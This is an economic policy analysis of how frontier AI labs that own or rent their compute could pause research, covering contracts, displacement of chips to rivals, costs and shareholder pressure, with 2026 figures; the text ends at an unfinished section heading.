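The big cloud contracts last much longer. Anthropic's amended prospectus of 10 November lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The company expects to incur $451.6 billion of this before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. If the contracts reserve machines and Anthropic can keep paying, it could pause for three years and still hold a great deal of capacity.

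In a pause of several years, the machines a lab already has matter less than the ones it stops adding. Suppose a lab with five gigawatts had planned to double its capacity every year. If it stops expanding for two years but keeps all its contracts, it will still have five gigawatts instead of the planned twenty. Other companies can order the chips and power for the remaining fifteen, three quarters of the capacity the lab would have had.

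An owner that stops buying chips gives up the same fifteen gigawatts. How much future capacity a pausing lab keeps from its rivals therefore depends on how much it has already committed to take, not on whether it owns its existing machines. A renter with firm contracts for 2029 may keep more of that capacity from its rivals than an owner that buys its chips one year at a time.

Anthropic's future capacity is only partly firm. It has agreed to take more compute on Google's chips between 2028 and 2031, from Google and other suppliers, and estimates the cost at $125 billion to $150 billion. The final cost depends partly on how much the suppliers deliver, how Anthropic deploys it and whether the deal's deployment conditions are met. Sean notes that Microsoft has told investors that some of the chips it rents from other companies are arriving late. If Anthropic paused, it could cancel any block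 of its order that Microsoft failed to deliver, and Microsoft could then give that capacity to another customer or keep it.

An owner has a clearer advantage once a renter's contracts end, because it can keep its old machines idle for as long as it likes, while the renter has to renew its contracts or give its machines back. By then the chips may be five years old and far weaker than new ones, but they may still be worth renting, as H100s were during the shortage of 2026.

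### What Google could do with the chips

Google's position matters most among the suppliers because it owns a frontier lab, Google DeepMind. If Google regained control of Anthropic's chips, it could give them to DeepMind, rent them to another lab, or use them for search and advertising. It could also rent fewer Nvidia chips from SpaceX, leaving those chips available to someone else.

If Anthropic paused and gave up the TPUs it rents from Google, the quickest way for Google to use them for rival research would be to give them to DeepMind. DeepMind already uses TPUs, so Google would not have to adapt its training software to a new type of chip. Another developer might need months to do that. Adapting software would probably be a bigger obstacle with Trainium, the chip Amazon designed, since fewer developers have software that runs well on it.

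If half of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025 came from Google, and Google moved that half to DeepMind during a pause, DeepMind's compute would rise by about 38%, based on Epoch AI's estimates of the two labs' fleets. By the square-root rule, its research capacity would rise by about 17%, so over a two-month pause it would gain roughly ten days' worth of research. This rough calculation is close to the worst case for these chips, because it assumes that Anthropic stops using them for both research and customers, and that Google has the right to take them.

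Google might be quite content for Anthropic to stay paused. It bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares under an agreement signed in March 2026, and it would lose money on them if a pause made Anthropic less valuable. But it would still collect the minimum payments, about $16.5 billion in an average year, and its own models would face a weaker competitor.

### Whether a supplier or shareholder could force a restart

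Suppliers have almost no formal say in Anthropic's decisions. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its business partners mainly hold shares that carry no votes except where the law requires them. The seven co-founders have 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a company they set up. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects a majority of the directors.

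Anthropic sold $81.3 billion of shares in its November listing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The new shareholders can vote but cannot outvote the founders. If they disliked a pause, they could sell their shares. They could also sue, but Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh its stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Insiders, many of whom own shares, would therefore have most of the say over whether to resume.

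Suppliers have some financial leverage over a lab that pauses. Anthropic can ask Google for up to $20 billion more until December 2030, but part of the money depends on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months, and Google can delay payment if Anthropic misses its targets. A pause that left Anthropic without competitive products could make it miss them. Amazon has promised up to $15 billion in $5 billion installments, each tied to a compute capacity milestone. Anthropic might miss these milestones if it refused new capacity during a long pause. It might still qualify if it accepted the machines and left them idle, but it redacted the units in which the milestones are measured, which would show whether idle machines count.

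These two sums total $35 billion. Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before its listing, and $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the following twelve months. Losing the extra finance would hurt Anthropic but would not force it to resume training within a few months.

Over several years, the minimum payments would put more pressure on Anthropic than any request from a supplier. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the company as saying "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. Many of its customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, but Anthropic cannot easily leave its largest suppliers. Amodei has said that the company plans for growth near the tenth percentile of its forecasts so that it can still pay if demand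 disappoints. That margin might also cover a pause, though probably not one that drove away most of its customers.

Microsoft has more formal influence at OpenAI, where it owned about 27% of the company after a restructuring in October 2025. But the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's board, so Microsoft could not order a restart either. Microsoft's leverage, like Google's over Anthropic, would be greatest when the lab next needed more machines than its contracts guaranteed.

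## How an owner can idle, repurpose or sell its machines

A firm that trains on its own machines can leave them idle during a pause, use them for other work, or rent them out. Idling them slows the firm without helping its rivals, unless the firm also cancels its orders for new chips, which rivals could then buy. Using the machines for other work also keeps them from rivals, but it may hardly slow the firm's own progress. Renting them out can help rivals just as much as when a lab that rents its machines returns them.

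### Leaving machines idle

An owner normally has the right to exclude, the legal power to keep everyone else from using its property. It can switch off a data centre without asking anyone and keep it off for as long as it likes. But an owner gives up this power over any machines it rents out. If SpaceX decided to pause, its contracts would require it to keep the chips it rents to Anthropic running until at least the spring of 2027.

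When an owner idles machines it was using itself, everyone else can still rent the same amount of compute at the same price. The effect on the owner depends on which work stops. If the idle chips were training its largest model, the pause will probably delay that model by about as long as it lasts. If the owner spreads the cut across all its research, it loses a smaller share of its research capacity than of its chips. By the square-root rule, a lab that idles half of its research chips keeps 71% of its research capacity, and it would have to idle three quarters of them to halve that capacity.

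Buying coal deposits and leaving them in the ground is a close parallel from climate economics. Harstad (2012), in *Buy Coal! A Case for Supply-Side Environmental Policy*, models a coalition of countries that wants to limit emissions while other countries ignore them. The other countries offset part of the coalition's cut, an effect called leakage. This happens when the coalition burns less fuel, and also when it mines less, because the price then rises and the others mine more. Harstad notes that most estimates put leakage at 5% to 25% of the coalition's cut.

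The coalition only has to buy the deposits that cost about as much to mine as the coal sells for. Suppose coal sells for $60 a tonne, and a country outside the coalition mines every deposit that costs less than that to dig. The coalition buys the country's deposits that cost between $50 and $70 a tonne. They are cheap to buy, because even the best of them would earn only $10 a tonne at the current price. The coalition then reduces its own mining, and the price rises towards $70. The country cannot respond by mining more, because it has sold the deposits that the higher price would make profitable. In Harstad's model, once countries have made every such trade that benefits both sides, the world burns the ideal amount of fuel, even though some countries never joined the coalition.

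Like the coalition after its purchase, an owner that idles its chips holds a resource and can keep others from using it. Harstad adds that leasing the deposits may be enough, and may be safer than buying them if the other country might nationalise what it has sold. The argument depends on the power to keep the resource unused, which a lease can provide as well as ownership can.

Leasing works better for withholding chips than for withholding coal. Coal will still burn in fifty years, so the coalition would have to keep renewing its leases. A chip loses most of its value for frontier research within several years, so a lab with a firm five-year lease on new chips can withhold them for most of the period when rivals would want them.

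The comparison fails on new supply. Harstad admits that his result weakens if countries can search for new deposits, because a higher fuel price gives them more reason to look. Nobody has to search for chips, since factories make more every year. JPMorgan estimates that 23.3 million AI chips will ship in 2027, so an owner that idled a million chips would be holding back about sixteen days of that year's supply.

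### Cancelling orders for new chips

An owner that stops research for a year or more has little use for the new chips it has ordered. If it cancels the orders, the chipmaker can sell the chips to its other customers, including the companies that supply rival labs.

SpaceX shows how large this effect could be. Analysts at the Japanese bank Nomura think SpaceX became Nvidia's largest customer in the second half of 2026, according to *Anthropic要跑？*, an article on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体. They expect 20% to 40% of the NVL72 racks Nvidia ships in 2027 to go to Musk. Each rack links 72 of Nvidia's most advanced chips.

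SpaceX had about 1.7 gigawatts of computing capacity running at the end of September, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026). Musk had predicted 2.5 to 3 gigawatts by the end of the year and about 10 more in 2027. If he is right and SpaceX pauses in January, idling 3 gigawatts and cancelling its planned additions, it would withhold 3 gigawatts from its rivals but release chips for 10 gigawatts to them. His forecast may well be too high, but even if SpaceX had planned to add only 3 gigawatts, cancelling them would release as much capacity as idling withheld.

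Google designs its own chips, but it could cause displacement in the same way. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Google's TPUs, also supplies other chip designers. If Google ordered fewer TPUs, TSMC could use some of the spare capacity to make more chips for Nvidia and Amazon, though these would take months to reach buyers.

An owner can prevent this by accepting the new chips and leaving them in their boxes, but doing so is very expensive. This is barely a problem in a six-week pause, because the owner will want the chips soon after they arrive.

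### Giving the machines other work

Most owners would probably rather use their machines for other work than leave them idle. The obvious choice is to serve more customers, which earns money that can pay for research later. According to Forlini, Anthropic earned $11.6 billion in revenue and spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026. That is a little over two dollars of revenue for every dollar spent on compute, including compute used for research, which earned nothing directly.

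Suppose a lab's research machines cost $1 billion a month, and it uses them to serve customers during a two-month pause. If it earns $2 for every dollar of compute, it takes in $4 billion, enough to double its research compute for four months after the pause ends. By the square-root rule, doubling the compute makes research about 41% faster, so over those four months the lab would recover more than a month and a half of the two months it lost.

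This optimistic case assumes that customers want all the extra capacity at the same price, that serving them costs nothing beyond the compute, and that the lab can find twice as many machines afterwards. Finding that many would have been hard during the 2026 shortage.

Rivals might also benefit when a pausing lab serves more customers. If it wins those customers from its competitors, they lose revenue but need fewer machines for inference, and they can move the spare ones to research. The effect would be small while labs are turning customers away, because they would have other customers waiting. An owner that also rents machines could free compute for rivals more directly. Google, for example, rents chips from SpaceX. If Google moved the work on those chips to machines that its researchers had stopped using and gave up the rental, SpaceX could offer the chips to another lab.

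A lab that pauses for safety reasons is likely to use at least some of its machines for safety research. It could train small models with deliberate flaws to see whether tests detect them, or run thousands of trials to find out when a model misbehaves. Some safety research also makes models more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer, began largely as alignment research. It then helped turn text predictors into chatbots that people would pay for. Stopping a model from cheating its grader can also make it more capable, because a model that cannot cheat on a coding test has to learn to write code that works.

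Safety research can also shorten the pause. If a lab has held back a model because its safeguards are not ready, better safeguards let it release the model sooner. That is a good reason to use the machines this way, but it means the lab's progress may slow by less than one would expect from the number of chips it moved.

Experiments and data generation do the most to undo a pause. Suppose a lab delays a three-month training run by two months, uses the chips for experiments, and finds a way to reach the same result with 20% less compute. The run then takes 2.4 months and finishes about six weeks late instead of two months late. With a 40% saving, it would finish less than four weeks late. The lab may also discover a flaw in its original plan that would have delayed it longer than the pause did.

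The lab could also use its existing models to prepare training data. The models can write practice problems, attempt them many times and keep the answers that pass a check, which gives the next training run more and better material. This is all inference, so the lab could truthfully say that it was not training anything. Outsiders would need to audit what the chips were running to know whether research had slowed down.

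An owner has no special advantage here, because a lab that rents reserved machines can usually make the same switches. The renter also has at least as much reason to, since it pays for the machines whether or not it switches.

### How SpaceX came to rent Colossus 1 to Anthropic

In the best-documented case of an owner renting its machines to a frontier rival, the owner had trouble using the data centre itself. Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, built Colossus 1 in 122 days with whatever Nvidia chips it could get. The data centre ended up with about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 newer GB200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*. In a large training run, every chip has to finish one step before any can start the next, so the fast chips sat idle until the slow ones finished.

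xAI was reportedly using only 11% of its chips' theoretical computing power, while Google and Meta typically use 40% or more. *Anthropic Locks Every Compute Channel While xAI Rents Out Its Castle* traces the figure to an internal memo in which xAI's president, Michael Nicolls, called it "embarrassingly low" and set a target of 50%. This does not mean that 89% of the chips were idle, since a chip that is running inefficiently also lowers the figure.

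xAI had already rented tens of thousands of chips to Cursor, a maker of coding software that SpaceX later acquired. It moved its own training to Colossus II, a newer site nearby. The company's other sites were more than ten miles from Colossus 1, which added to the trouble of linking them, according to Constantin. Anthropic wanted Colossus 1 mainly for inference, which does not require all the chips to work in step.

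On 6 May 2026, Anthropic announced the deal, for more than 300 megawatts, and doubled the five-hour usage limits for its coding tool, Claude Code (*Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*). By June the deal had grown to about 325,000 chips across both Colossus sites, so the monthly fee of $1.25 billion came to a little over $5 per chip-hour. Analysts at Mirae Asset Securities, a South Korean investment bank, had estimated that Colossus 1 alone could earn $5 billion to $6 billion a year, or about $3 per chip-hour, but the final deal also included newer chips at Colossus II.

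The companies then enlarged the deal again. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the terms in the two companies' prospectuses.

| | SpaceX's prospectus, June 2026 | Anthropic's prospectus, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment at full delivery | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
| Total | $43.75–46.25 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| When either side may first give 90 days' notice | About August 2026 | January and March 2027 |

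Musk said SpaceX had leased Colossus to Anthropic for 180 days, although news reports in May described a three-year deal. SpaceX wanted to be able to take the machines back, and Musk wrote that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's". He also promised Anthropic "a reasonable off-ramp", according to The Standard's *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic*.

Musk also claimed a right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, says that Musk would presumably decide what counted as harm, which made the deal a new kind of supply risk for Anthropic. Once the fixed terms end, SpaceX will be able to leave the deal without such a reason.

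American regulators asked SpaceX why it had not filed the Anthropic contracts with its prospectus. SpaceX replied that it did not depend on the contracts, partly because the machines "would easily be redeployed to other customers" during the shortage, or could run its own models. SpaceX had a motive to make this sound easy, since it was arguing against having to publish them. Still, it told its regulator that it could quickly find new customers for hundreds of thousands of chips, which is what the displacement argument assumes about suppliers.

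The rental business has since become central to SpaceX. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the company's AI revenue nearly tripled to $7.6 billion in the third quarter, overtaking revenue from Starlink, its satellite internet service. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by late November SpaceX was making more than half its money from those rentals. Musk had sidelined internal projects such as Grok Imagine, which generates images and video, and warned engineers that wasting chips could get them fired, because other companies would pay for the same capacity. He also warned that renting out compute might be more profitable than developing new AI. At a company with these priorities, a manager would have a hard time justifying an idle data centre.

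In November, after reports that Anthropic might stop renting machines from SpaceX in mid-2027, Musk said SpaceX would be glad to have them back. SpaceX could use them for its own Grok models or rent them to someone else.

SpaceX had not paused, so its case is only a partial guide to what a pausing owner would do. Colossus 1 was poorly suited to SpaceX's own training, and the company was about to list its shares while its AI business was losing money. An owner pausing for safety reasons would be deciding about its best machines and would want them back when the pause ended, so it might prefer to give them other work or rent them out only for short periods. But rivals would also want to rent those machines most.

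### Meta's plan to sell spare capacity

Meta had willing buyers before it had a cloud business. TechRadar's *Meta cloud computing business definitely on the table* quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as saying that companies came to Meta "almost every week" asking to buy access to its models, or to buy compute for more than Meta had paid. He said Meta might sell any capacity it turned out not to need.

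On 1 July 2026, Bloomberg reported that Meta was developing a cloud business to sell computing power and access to AI models (Griffin and Wagner, *Meta building cloud business to sell excess AI compute*). Semafor's *Meta cashes in on its excesses* (2026) described the plan as a sign that too few people were using Meta's own models, and noted that the buyers would include Meta's competitors. Later in July, Anthropic was reportedly in talks to become a buyer.

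Meta's shares rose 8.8% the day the plan was reported, while shares in CoreWeave and Nebius, two cloud companies that would compete with it, fell 13.9% and 17%, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta shares jump 9% on reported plan to offer AI infrastructure services* (2026). Meta expected to spend up to $145 billion in 2026 on data centres and other long-term investments, and shareholders could now hope to recover some of that money sooner.

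If Meta paused its AI research, its shareholders would probably want it to rent out the idle machines as well. Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's votes, so he could refuse. But once Meta has salespeople, contracts and customers waiting for machines, refusing would mean turning away business it had sought.

### What Google Cloud would do with DeepMind's chips

If Google DeepMind stopped its capabilities research, Google could leave the chips idle, use them for its own products, or rent them out through its cloud business. Anthropic would be one of the most likely customers, because its software already runs on Google's TPUs and it has agreed to take about 5 gigawatts of capacity from Google and Broadcom, starting in 2027.

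Google also has a financial reason to supply Anthropic. Sean points out that Google receives Anthropic's minimum payments only as it delivers the capacity. If the contract allows early delivery, Google could use DeepMind's chips to collect some of that money sooner. Google also owns shares in Anthropic, so it would recover part of what it lost by pausing if the extra capacity helped Anthropic do better.

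By a rough calculation from Epoch AI's estimates of the two labs' fleets, Anthropic's compute would rise by about 66% if half of DeepMind's compute was for research, as at OpenAI, and Google rented all of that half to Anthropic. If Anthropic kept dividing its compute between research and customers as before, the square-root rule implies that its research capacity would rise by about 29%. Over a two-month pause by DeepMind, Anthropic would gain about two and a half weeks of extra progress. That is more than the ten days DeepMind would gain in the reverse case, if Anthropic paused and Google took back the chips it rents to Anthropic.

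The real gain would probably be smaller, since Google would have other uses for some of the chips and could not move them all at once. The calculation still shows that owning its machines does not by itself protect a firm's pause from displacement.

If Google rented the chips only to customers that do not develop frontier models, such as banks and retailers, some computing capacity would still reach its rivals. A bank that moved its work to Google would need fewer machines from its old cloud supplier, which could then rent the freed machines to a frontier lab.

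To keep all of the compute freed by a pause from rivals, Google would have to leave the machines idle or give them work that it would not otherwise have done. It can do either because it owns the machines, but any owner with a cloud business has a reason not to withhold them. A lab that rents its machines under contracts that forbid subletting cannot rent them to a rival, even if it is tempted to.

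## What a pause costs an owner and a renter

A firm that leaves its machines idle to keep them from rivals gives up what they could have earned in their best other use, which economists call the opportunity cost. This cost never appears in the firm's accounts, but with chip rents as high as they were in late 2026, it can be much larger than the costs that do.

### The kinds of cost

Some expenses continue whether or not anyone uses the machines. A renter with a take-or-pay contract still owes its rent. An owner has already paid for its chips, but its accounts spread the price over the years it expects to use them, and this charge, called depreciation, continues while the chips sit idle. If the owner borrowed to buy them, it also owes interest. A pause causes none of these expenses, since the lab would have had them anyway. The pause costs the lab the income it would have earned by using the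 machines, and adding rent or depreciation to that forgone income would count the same machines twice.

A lab may also lose sales if its next model arrives late. Anthropic took in about $890 million a week in the second quarter of 2026, so losing a tenth of its sales for six weeks would cost it about $535 million. Business customers can switch suppliers quickly. The Decoder reports that the founder of Retool, a software platform, preferred Anthropic's model but switched to OpenAI in the spring because Anthropic's service kept failing. It had been down for about 23 hours in 90 days. But Anthropic was short of compute at the time, and a pause in research would have freed machines that might have prevented some of those failures, so a pause can also help a lab keep customers.

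The cost of a lost lead is harder to estimate. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (2026) reported that Meta kept going when OpenAI slowed down in August. By late October, Meta had launched what Zuckerberg called its first frontier model. Labs with similar models have to compete on price. According to Phillips's *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (2026), a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic helped lower the price of tokens, the fragments of text that labs charge for. A lab that falls behind during a pause would probably have to cut its prices further.

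Restarting costs most for a lab that has given its machines back. After the 48% rise in B200 rents, a lab that gave up 100,000 of the chips in late August and rented the same number in late November would have paid about $225 million a month more, if it could find them. Rents can also fall. SpaceX cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 an hour to about $11 in the autumn, according to Parekh, so a lab that returned chips at the peak could have saved money. A lab that kept its machines, as an owner or under a long contract, does not have to gamble on future rents.

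Investors may also react badly to a pause, which would make it more expensive for the lab to raise money. How badly they react depends on the lab's finances and the form the pause takes.

### Six weeks with 100,000 chips

Suppose a lab stops using 100,000 chips for six weeks, about the length of Anthropic's delay. At $4 an hour, close to the rent for a Blackwell chip in April 2026, the machine time would be worth $403 million. EconoTimes put the rent for a B200 at $9.52 in late November, which more than doubles the figure:

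100,000 chips × 42 days × 24 hours × $9.52 = about $960 million

An owner's costs depend on what it paid for the machines. Cape Fear Advisors quote Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, as saying a gigawatt of AI infrastructure costs about $50 billion. If each chip needs two kilowatts, including cooling, 100,000 chips need 200 megawatts and cost about $10 billion to install. Spread over five years, that comes to about $230 million for the six weeks. Switching the chips off would save some upkeep and about $14 million in electricity, assuming a price of $70 per megawatt-hour.

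What a renter pays depends mostly on the length of its contract. Cape Fear Advisors found that customers paid about $40 million a year per megawatt on contracts of three to six months, but only $9.7 million to $18.7 million on five-year contracts. For the machines in the example, that is about $920 million on a short contract and $220 million to $430 million on a long one. The table uses an assumed price of $4 an hour for the renter with a five-year contract.

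| What the lab does | Its bill for the six weeks | What it gives up by keeping the chips | Chips others can rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands back chips on short rental | Nothing | Nothing | 100,000 |
| Keeps renewing short rentals and leaves the chips idle | $960 million in rent | The same $960 million, which it could have saved | None |
| Leaves chips idle under a five-year take-or-pay contract | $403 million in rent | Up to $960 million from subletting | None |
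| Leaves its own chips idle | $230 million in depreciation | About $945 million in rent, after electricity | None |

A renter whose contract forbids subletting could not collect the $960 million directly. But its supplier could rent the chips to someone else for more than twice what the lab pays, so the supplier would have good reason to pay the lab to give them up. A lab that refused such an offer would forgo much of the $960 million.

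### A cheap pause or a contained one

The cheapest pause in the table is the only one that leaves 100,000 chips for other companies to rent. In the other three, the lab keeps the chips from its rivals and gives up roughly their market rent. Owning the chips changes whom the lab pays and when, but makes little difference to the total cost. To keep the chips idle, a lab has to forgo the rent another user would pay if it owns them, or pay that rent itself if it doesn't.

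Withholding chips from rivals during a pause therefore costs most when chips are scarce, which is also when rivals would gain most from them. If the chips rented for $5 an hour, the price SpaceX was asking for H200s, withholding them would cost $504 million instead of $960 million. But in a market with that much spare supply, rivals could find chips elsewhere, so withholding these would slow them less.

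The cost also depends on how long the pause lasts. Few tenants would move in for only six weeks, so $960 million is probably too high for a pause as short as Anthropic's. In a pause of several years, the owner would otherwise rent the machines out on long contracts, at much lower prices. At Cape Fear Advisors' five-year prices, keeping the example's 200 megawatts empty would cost $1.9 billion to $3.7 billion a year, compared with $8 billion at short-term prices.

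At these prices, a lab on short contracts can hand machines back cheaply when it pauses, but it pays two to four times as much all year for that freedom. For 200 megawatts the difference is at least $4.3 billion a year, while handing the machines back for six weeks saves about $920 million. No lab would rent this way just to make a pause affordable. Labs with short contracts, such as Anthropic for part of its compute, more likely signed them because they needed machines quickly.

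Most of the money spent on containment does not slow rivals. If frontier rivals would have taken 30% of the freed chips, as in the earlier fixed-supply example, a lab that idles 100,000 chips keeps only about 30,000 from them. Idling the chips for six weeks costs about $9,600 per chip, or $32,000 for each chip kept from a rival. That second figure would be higher still if suppliers would have responded to the pause by building less. The money is better spent if a single close competitor would have taken the whole site.

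A lab that pauses can use its chips for safety research instead of leaving them idle. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI shifted resources towards safety when it paused in August. The opportunity cost is the same either way, because the lab still gives up the rent it could have charged for the chips, but the lab gets some research in return.

Commercial labs with more machines than they need tend to cut their costs by renting them out. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* describes developers who had committed to more capacity than they could use and were looking for others to take it. They had not paused for safety reasons, but a paused lab with a long contract would also have spare machines and could find tenants the same way.

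### What ownership changes

Containment costs an owner and a renter about the same in total, but they pay for it differently. The owner's $230 million of depreciation accounts for money it spent earlier. If it bought the chips with its own money, it has little to pay during the pause beyond staff and basic upkeep. The renter with a five-year contract must pay $403 million in cash. An owner can therefore leave machines idle for a long time without running short of money, but only because it spent $10 billion on them beforehand. A renter could have kept that $10 billion in the bank and used it to pay the rent.

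Borrowing removes much of this advantage. Six weeks' interest on $10 billion is about $80 million at 7% a year and $173 million at 15%. Both rates are realistic. Rike and Buchanan (2026) report in *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* that CoreWeave paid 7% on 96% of its debt, while buyers of its newer, plain bonds wanted returns of 15% to 16%. The lower rate reflected the strong credit ratings of most of CoreWeave's signed customers. Lenders to a data centre count on rent from its tenants, and an idle data centre has no tenants to pay it.

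If a lab that owns its chips stops paying a loan secured on them, the lender can seize the chips and sell them, perhaps to a rival. A lab with such a loan can therefore keep others from using its chips only while it can make the payments, much as a renter can only while it can pay the rent.

Owners and renters can both use machines idled by a pause to serve paying customers, and in 2026 some labs had customers waiting. In September, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month ChatGPT plan because it lacked the compute to serve them, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). If OpenAI had paused some of its research, it could have used the freed chips to reopen the plan.

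By November, serving customers looked less attractive than renting out the machines. Phillips reports that chip rents had risen during the year while token prices had plunged. Customers were using more AI, but growth in their spending had slowed sharply. An economist at Ramp, a company that tracks business spending, said the heaviest users were slowing down the most. A pausing lab that moved all its research chips to inference might therefore have to cut its prices to keep them busy. The earlier estimate of two dollars of revenue for each dollar of compute, based on Anthropic's second quarter, may be too high for the end of the year.

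These prices would push an owner towards renting out its machines, which helps rivals more than using them to serve its own customers does. Google has the most ways to do this. Its cloud business took in $30.7 billion in the third quarter, about twice as much as a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Google also sells complete systems of its TPUs, so it could sell freed chips as well as rent them out. A lab with only its own subscribers to serve would run out of profitable uses sooner, and might find it easier to leave its remaining chips idle.

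### How much each company could afford

Owners also tend to have other businesses that can pay for a pause. Alphabet, Google's parent, made an operating profit of $40.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, most of it from search and advertising. Meta (2026) reported an operating profit of $13.0 billion. The table compares both companies with Anthropic and OpenAI, which have to pay for compute with AI revenue and investors' money.

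| Company | Operating result, third quarter of 2026 | Main spending on computing in the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $40.6 billion profit | $51.4 billion of capital spending |
| Meta | $13.0 billion profit | $34.9 billion of capital spending |
| Anthropic | $0.6 billion loss | $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure |
| OpenAI | No public accounts | About $12.5 billion, a quarter of its planned compute budget for the year |

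The figures in the last column are not directly comparable, because capital spending pays for equipment that lasts for years and some of it goes on things other than AI. But the difference in profits is large. The $960 million forgone over six weeks would equal about 5% of Alphabet's operating profit for the same period and 16% of Meta's. If the pause idled five times as many chips, it would cost $4.8 billion, about a quarter of Alphabet's profit and four fifths of Meta's. Alphabet could bear that for years and Meta for a while, though Meta's profit had already fallen by 37% in a year as its costs rose by 68%. Gerut (2026), in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, attributes the squeeze on profit to legal settlements as well as AI spending.

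Both companies were nevertheless spending more cash than they brought in. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, reports that Alphabet's capital spending was 121% of its operating cash flow. Alphabet covered the gap by selling $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of shares, and it bought back no stock. It needed to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the final quarter to meet its plan for the year. Meta's shortfall was smaller, at $2.12 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026). Alphabet's profits could still sustain a pause, but it had come to depend partly on outside investors to pay for its expansion.

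Anthropic had no such profits, but it had about $213 billion, counting its cash at the end of September and the proceeds from the shares it sold in November. Even with no revenue, that would cover its commitments for about three years if they stayed at the next year's level, before counting salaries and other costs. Anthropic could afford to hold 100,000 idle chips for six weeks about as easily as Meta could. A long pause would be harder for it, because its commitments keep growing and it has no advertising business to replenish its cash.

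OpenAI's position is harder to judge because it doesn't publish its accounts. Its planned compute budget of $50 billion for 2026 equals about sixteen weeks of Alphabet's operating profit. OpenAI has to raise much of what it spends from investors, who expect it to grow, so a long pause would probably threaten its funding sooner than Alphabet's.

### Whether shareholders would tolerate idle machines

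Some people might expect a pause to be harder for owners because their shareholders can see what they have bought. Alphabet's total assets rose from $595 billion to just over $1 trillion in the first nine months of 2026, and its investors will want a return on that money. Alphabet's shares fell 9% in October when its results missed forecasts, according to *Alphabet earnings miss Wall Street expectations* (Huamani, 2026).

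But shareholders can see the machines much more easily than whether anyone is using them. Alphabet recorded $8.4 billion of depreciation in the third quarter. The $230 million for the chips in the example would be less than 3% of that, whether or not the chips were running. The accounts don't show the rent that Alphabet turned down. Investors would be more likely to learn of a large pause from slower growth at Google Cloud, which had $567.7 billion of contracted revenue still to earn, or from an announcement by Google.

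A renter's idle machines are, if anything, easier to spot. The renter records its rent as an expense in the same quarter, so the lab with the five-year contract would report $403 million of costs for idle chips, against the owner's $230 million. Investors can also see Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft in its prospectus, and these average about $3.9 billion every six weeks.

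Owners have fixed payments too. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, found that Alphabet had $924.4 billion of purchase commitments and $130.5 billion of data centre and energy leases that had not yet started. It had also guaranteed up to $98.5 billion of payments for other companies' data centres and power equipment. Even without the guarantees, Alphabet's commitments exceed Anthropic's $900.9 billion, but they equal only about two years of Alphabet's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic's equal about nineteen years of its revenue at the second-quarter rate, although that revenue is growing quickly and some of the payments run to 2045. The minimum payments therefore constrain a renter like Anthropic at least as much as shareholders constrain an owner, and probably more if the pause is long.

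Shareholders may have more influence over the form of a pause than over whether it happens. Even where founders hold most of the votes, a falling share price matters to a company that needs to raise money. Many shareholders were already uneasy about spending on AI and might welcome a pause that reduced it. If Alphabet had cut its capital spending by 18% in the third quarter, it could have covered the rest from its own cash. Meta would have needed to cut only 6% of the $34.91 billion reported in EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). Investors would thus have reason to object to a pause in which an owner keeps buying chips and leaves them switched off, and to favour one in which it cancels chip orders and rents out spare machines, which would leave more chips for rivals.

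## Whether rivals can trust a pause and answer it

A lab gets more for the money it spends on idle machines if its rivals slow down too. A lone pause delays only that lab, but if its closest competitors also stop, everyone reaches the next level of capability later. Competitors will consider stopping only if they have evidence that the lab has stopped and some reason to expect that it will stay stopped.

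A lab can show rivals that it has paused without making the pause hard to reverse, and vice versa. If Google switched off DeepMind's research chips and let inspectors in, rivals would know that DeepMind had paused, but also that Google could switch the chips on again the next day. If a lab that rents its compute gave up 100,000 chips during the shortage of 2026, rivals could be fairly sure that it would struggle to replace them quickly, but they might not know what it was doing with the chips it still had.

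### Commitment and spare machines

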